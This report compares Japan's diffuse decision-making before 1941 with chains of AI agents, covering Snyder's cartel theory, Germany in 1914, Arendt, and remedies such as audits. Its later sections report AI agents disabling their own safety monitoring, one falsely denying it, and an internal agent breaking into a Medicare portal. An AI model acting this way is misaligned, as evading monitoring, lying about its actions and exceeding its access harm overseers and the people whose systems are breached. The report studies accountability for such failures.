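Unclear authority at the top is less useful for explaining December 1941, when the army and navy waited for formal approval and nobody disobeyed. Militaries can also rebel without such ambiguity. Spanish officers repeatedly rose against their governments in the nineteenth century, though they had no secluded emperor in whose name they could claim to act. However, they usually wanted to replace the government at home rather than conquer a province without its approval.

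### Trading favors

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offers a theory, meant for several countries, of why great powers expand until they provoke an alliance too strong for them. He argues that in some states a few concentrated groups, such as an army, a navy, landowners and heavy industry, share power in what he calls a cartel. Each supports the others' favorite project in return for support for its own. The public bears most of the burden, and the groups tell it that expansion will make the country safe.

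An example with invented figures shows how such a bargain can hurt even the groups that make it. Suppose three groups each have a project that is worth 5 to them and costs the country 10. Each group pays a tenth of each project's cost, and everyone else pays the remaining seven tenths.

1. If all three projects go ahead, each group gains 5 and pays 3, for a profit of 2. Everyone else loses 21.
2. Suppose that all three together also provoke a hostile alliance, which costs the country another 30, or 3 for each group. Each now ends up with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and would have been better off with no projects at all.
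3. If one group alone gives up its project, the alliance does not form. But that group still pays 2 for the others' projects and gains nothing, which leaves it with −2. So it keeps its project.

Snyder sees this pattern in Germany before 1914. Landowners got grain tariffs, which hurt Russia. Industrialists and the navy got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army planned a quick attack on France through Belgium. Each policy had its own supporters, and together the policies helped give Germany three powerful enemies.

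The Japanese policy paper of 2 July 1941 fits this theory well. The army kept its war in China and its hopes of fighting the Soviet Union, and the navy got an advance to the south. Shimada's request for steel in the autumn also looks like part of such a trade. The theory also explains why double-entry drafting could be dangerous as well as muddled, since Japan tried to carry out every policy listed.

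Unlike Maruyama, Snyder includes countries that should behave differently from Japan. He expects Britain and the United States to pull back sooner because the voters who pay for expansion can vote out its supporters. He also expects a unified leadership, such as the Soviet Politburo after Stalin, to consider the costs to the whole state. A single dictator may either show restraint or overexpand. But it is hard to measure how much of a cartel a government is without looking at whether it overexpanded. Also, Oikawa's navy did not want war in October 1941, so at least one of the groups that made the bargain had lost control of it.

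### Who ruled in Berlin?

Japan's army had modeled its general staff on Prussia's, and Imperial Germany had much the same gap at the top of its government. The chancellor ran civil policy, the chief of the general staff reported directly to the Kaiser, and nobody below the Kaiser could give orders to both.

Germany's civilian and military leaders gave Austria-Hungary conflicting advice at the end of July 1914, after it had attacked Serbia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation, while the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, telegraphed his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, to mobilize against Russia. Conrad later recalled that when he read the message out on 31 July, the Austrian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, asked who ruled in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann. American diplomats in 1941 could have asked the same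 about Konoe, Japan's prime minister, and Tōjō, his army minister.

The next day a report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke answered that he could not improvise the movement of a million men. He treated his own timetable as a fact that policy had to fit. Wilhelm nevertheless ordered a halt at the border of Luxembourg. He let Moltke continue that night, after learning the report was a misunderstanding.

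Germany had an institutional flaw like Japan's, and Europeans noticed it at the time, but this does not mean that Germany drifted into war. Wilhelm and Bethmann promised Austria-Hungary their support in early July 1914, knowing that Russia might intervene. Following the German historian Fritz Fischer, many scholars think Germany's leaders wanted a war or knowingly risked one. As in Tokyo, the government was confused, but several people in it had made definite choices.

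The Nazi state was divided in a different way. Franz Neumann, a political scientist who had fled Germany, wrote in *Behemoth* (1942) that party, army, bureaucracy and industry each ruled a part of the country and bargained with one another. Later historians described agencies that did the same work and fought over it. The foreign ministry, for instance, competed with a party office under Alfred Rosenberg and with Joachim von Ribbentrop's private bureau. The cabinet stopped meeting in 1938. Ian Kershaw has described officials "working towards the Führer", which meant guessing what Hitler wanted and competing to do it. Maruyama had said something similar about Japanese ministers and the emperor.

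Yet Hitler could decide on war by himself. He ordered the attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, called it off on the evening of the 25th, and launched it on 1 September. Agencies can therefore compete even when one person is clearly responsible for the decision. No one in Tokyo treated war as his own to start and stop, and Maruyama was right about this difference, even though he chose poor evidence for it.

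### Rule by Nobody

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that responsibility disappears in bureaucracies generally. In *On Violence* (1970) she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of government, because no one can be held responsible for what it does.

Her description fits Japan's many drafts and seals, but it also fits a good deal of modern government elsewhere, so on its own it explains little about 1941. The British, American and Soviet governments also had enormous bureaucracies, and they made very different decisions.

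Arendt did not accept the system as an excuse, either. Writing about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized deportations to the death camps, she argued that a court judges a person and has to ask why he agreed to be a cog in the machine. The Tokyo judges had asked ministers why they had not resigned, which is nearly the same question.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing only Japan in 1941 and Germany in 1914 is a weak test of whether divided authority leads to war, because both countries went to war. A fair test would choose countries by how they divided authority, regardless of the outcome.

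| State | How it divided authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1904–05 | The Meiji Constitution, with elder statesmen who could settle disputes | It chose war with Russia and made peace while it was ahead. |
| Japan, 1931–41 | The same constitution, with almost no elder statesmen left | Field officers seized Manchuria, and the leaders later agreed to a much wider war. |
| Germany, 1914 | Separate civil and military chiefs under the Kaiser | It backed Austria-Hungary and went to war. |
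| Poland-Lithuania, 18th century | A parliament that any single member could stop | It could hardly act at all, and its neighbors divided it among themselves. |
| Switzerland, 1939–45 | A council of seven equal ministers, deciding by majority | It stayed out of the war. |

The two Japanese cases are the most useful to compare, because the constitution was the same and the culture can't have changed completely in 35 years. The biggest institutional difference was that the elder statesmen had died by 1941. This supports Ishiba's argument, though Japan by then also faced an oil embargo and a war in China that it could not finish.

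Switzerland shows that a government can avoid war without a single head. But it was small and neutral, and it had no distant army that could start a conflict by itself. Its governing council also decided by majority, so one minister could not block its decisions. The Swiss case is therefore weak evidence of how such a council would have handled an empire.

In Poland-Lithuania, any member of parliament could stop the state from acting, which led to paralysis rather than expansion. The Japanese cabinet and high command also gave many people a veto, but the army in Manchuria could advance first and ask for approval later. Those with a veto could then block a withdrawal. A state where advancing is easier than withdrawing will tend to expand even if its leaders don't plan to.

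To test this idea, historians would need to list states whose armies could act without their government's approval and check how often each army had an opportunity to advance, how often it took one, and how often the government pulled it back. They would also have to allow for the strength of each state's neighbors and the rewards of conquest. The idea fits Manchuria and the long war in China, but it fits the attack on the United States much less well because that attack had full approval beforehand.

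## What the case suggests about chains of command made of AI agents

The Kwantung Army could seize territory first and ask for approval afterward. Companies now give work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These agents can also act before anyone has approved their actions. They often hand parts of their work to other agents, so a person's instruction may pass through several layers before a program acts on it.

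Nobody appears to have compared chains of command made of AI agents with Maruyama's system of irresponsibility, so the comparison is this report's own. Japanese scholars of computer ethics have come fairly close. In *ICTプロフェッショナリズムの現代的課題* ("Current Issues in ICT Professionalism"), Yamazaki Tatsuya (2020) warned that engineers' accountability was becoming so unclear that no one might take responsibility for harmful systems. Yamazaki, Murata and colleagues expect AI to worsen four problems that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Tōgō made an excuse much like blaming the computer when he told the Tokyo court that things take their course.

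### Who runs the agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among groups of AI agents into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion). Japan had all three. Kawabe and Mutaguchi probably both wanted to call off the Imphal offensive but could not coordinate, the army and navy fought over steel, and their joint policy papers let each service keep its favorite project even when this harmed the country.

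If one company runs a whole chain of agents, it can stop any of them, much as Kawabe could have ordered Mutaguchi to retreat from Imphal. But if a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent and a bank's, nobody has authority over all three, and the agents are more like Japan's army, navy and cabinet. The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved its own agents, so Imphal is the better comparison for them.

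An AI agent cannot take full responsibility for a decision, however much authority people give it, because no court can try it and it is unclear whether it treats any choice as its own. Every member of the Liaison Conference could have taken responsibility for the decision to go to war, whereas only the people around a chain of agents can take full responsibility for what the chain decides.

### An order that changes on the way down

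Suppose a finance director who wants to save money gives an instruction to an AI agent, which passes the work to a second agent, which passes it to a third.

| Who | Instruction given or action taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Director | "Cut our data storage costs by a fifth without harming customers." | |
| First agent | "Reduce our stored data by a fifth. Leave active customers' files alone." | A saving became a deletion, and "customers" became "active customers". |
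| Second agent | "Delete every file that nobody has opened for two years." | The protection for customers became a rule about dates. |
| Third agent | It deletes the files, including records that former customers need for a tax dispute. | Nothing. It followed its instruction exactly. |

Each change is defensible, since deleting data cuts costs and active customers tend to open their files. But the director never asked anyone to delete anything, and the third agent never received the condition about customers. If a former customer complains, the director can point to her original words, and the engineers can show that every agent followed its instruction reasonably well.

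Human staffs make the same mistake, as lower headquarters did when they dropped a condition from the Southern Army's instructions for Imphal. Even a small risk of loss at each handover adds up. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving a condition, independently of the others, the condition has an 86 percent chance of surviving three handovers (0.95³) and only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten (0.95¹⁰).

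The first agent could have prevented the harm by asking the director whether "cut costs" included deleting old records. Answering would have taken her a minute. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two real cases in which agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then denied doing so. OpenAI answered for these cases by disclosing them, but it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for them.

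### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into another's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

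- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September the team emailed an inbox where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.
- Staff at Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
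- The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In early October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

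A senior executive answered to an elected body within weeks of the government learning about the breach, which is more than any Japanese body ever got from the Liaison Conference. But an apology on behalf of a company does not establish who let the agent run without the usual safeguards or who should have been watching it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the executives could hardly claim they didn't know, because their own staff had told them what to expect.

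The Australian government called the program "a rogue AI agent". That phrase makes the program sound like Maruyama's outlaw, whose unruliness gives the officials an excuse. A 2026 article on the website AIhub objects to such language, arguing that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who decided how to train it, what to let it do and where to use it. It describes an "accountability vacuum" that arises when a system can do more on its own than existing methods of assigning responsibility can handle.

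Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI leaves gaps in accountability and in active responsibility (roughly, the duty to prevent harm), but not in culpability, or blameworthiness. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates being the author of an act from having a duty of care and from having to justify oneself. She finds that the debate about AI has concentrated on authorship and, to a lesser extent, justification.

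The Medicare breach supports both of them. OpenAI admitted that its agent had done it, so there was little dispute about that. It was harder to settle who had a duty to notice the breach in June and to tell the Australians in August. Australia's response mostly concerns this duty. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations in November but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation was to consider making companies report AI safety incidents by a deadline. The government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws of this type usually punish an organization for not stopping a harm, without requiring proof that anyone ordered it. The Tokyo judges reasoned the same way about ministers' responsibility for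 prisoners of war.

### Where the likeness fails

A company can record every instruction its agents receive and every action they take, whereas historians of 1941 have to work from minutes that the army wrote, private diaries and the memories of men on trial. But a record is useless until someone reads it, and OpenAI seems to have taken weeks to find the June breach in its own records. An agent's later account of its actions to its user is no substitute for the record, and after the false denial that OpenAI disclosed, such accounts deserve about as much trust as a defendant's testimony.

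Agents also have no careers to protect, so an agent, unlike Oikawa, loses nothing by saying that a plan will fail. Its user can ask the same question of a new copy that has not seen the first answer. This advantage is real but limited. Developers train agents to finish tasks, which may work like the Japanese army's habit of promoting zealous officers over cautious ones. The people who run the agents do have careers and, like the admirals, may be reluctant to stop a project that their company has announced.

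Japan's leaders had twelve weeks between the paper of 6 September and the final decision for war, long enough for a cabinet to fall and another to reopen the question. But a chain of AI agents can misread an instruction and delete files within minutes. Nobody can approve every step at that pace, so people have to decide beforehand what an agent may not touch and when it must stop and ask. A cautious company would also have its agents halt unless somebody renewed their permission, whereas the attack on Imphal went on until somebody ordered it to stop.

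Copies of one model may also make the same errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases (0.1³). If they are copies that fail on the same cases, all three miss it 10 percent of the time, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

The human chain was better in this respect because every headquarters above Mutaguchi had at least one officer who saw something wrong with his plan. A company can get some variety by using models from several developers, but models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes.

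### Three remedies, tried on Tokyo

People often try to fix unclear responsibility by naming an owner for each decision. Japan's government had something like this, since the constitution made each minister answer for his own advice. At the Ogikubo meeting, Oikawa even left the choice between war and peace to Konoe, but Konoe could not give the army orders.

A rule requiring the navy minister to say in writing whether the navy was willing to fight might well have helped. Mutō and Tōjō both claimed that a clear answer would change the army's position, and the minister could not have passed the question to anyone else. Naming someone as responsible would not have helped by itself. The owner of a chain of agents similarly needs the power to stop all of them, because a manager who is named as responsible but cannot stop them is in Konoe's position. The owner also needs enough information to know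 when to stop them, and a superior who will ask about it afterward.

Requiring written reasons would have helped less, because Japan's leaders already produced many documents, often using double-entry drafting that hid their disagreements. If each service had also had to write down separately what it thought the September policy committed it to, the disagreement would have been clear at once. But written records can also make it hard to back down, as the navy's admirals found in October after the strong language they had used in July.

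This remedy should work better for agents. They can restate an order in their own words at every handover, with little effort and no embarrassment, and mark what they have added or left out. In the storage example, if the director had looked, she would have seen the word "delete" at the first step.

The American government has chosen outside audit as the remedy, at least on paper. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Basu, who describes the one-page agreement as industry self-regulation, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

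The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

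The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access is a fair description of what happened to the Medicare portal. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

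Auditors on these terms would probably not have prevented the war in 1941. The students of the Total War Research Institute did something like an audit that summer, and Hara, the president of the Privy Council, questioned the September policy in front of the emperor, but none of them had the power to delay anything.

To make a difference, an auditor would have had to question the navy without the army in the room, then report to the emperor, the only person who could stop the preparations before the deadline. AI companies are easier to audit in this respect, because each has a board that can overrule its managers and a government that can pass laws if the board does not act. But none of the announced deadlines requires a company to stop anything when its auditor objects.

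Internal teams are in an even weaker position than outside auditors, whom an AI company can replace the following year but cannot transfer. The Japanese army removed its internal critics, Obata and Inada, before the attack on Imphal began.
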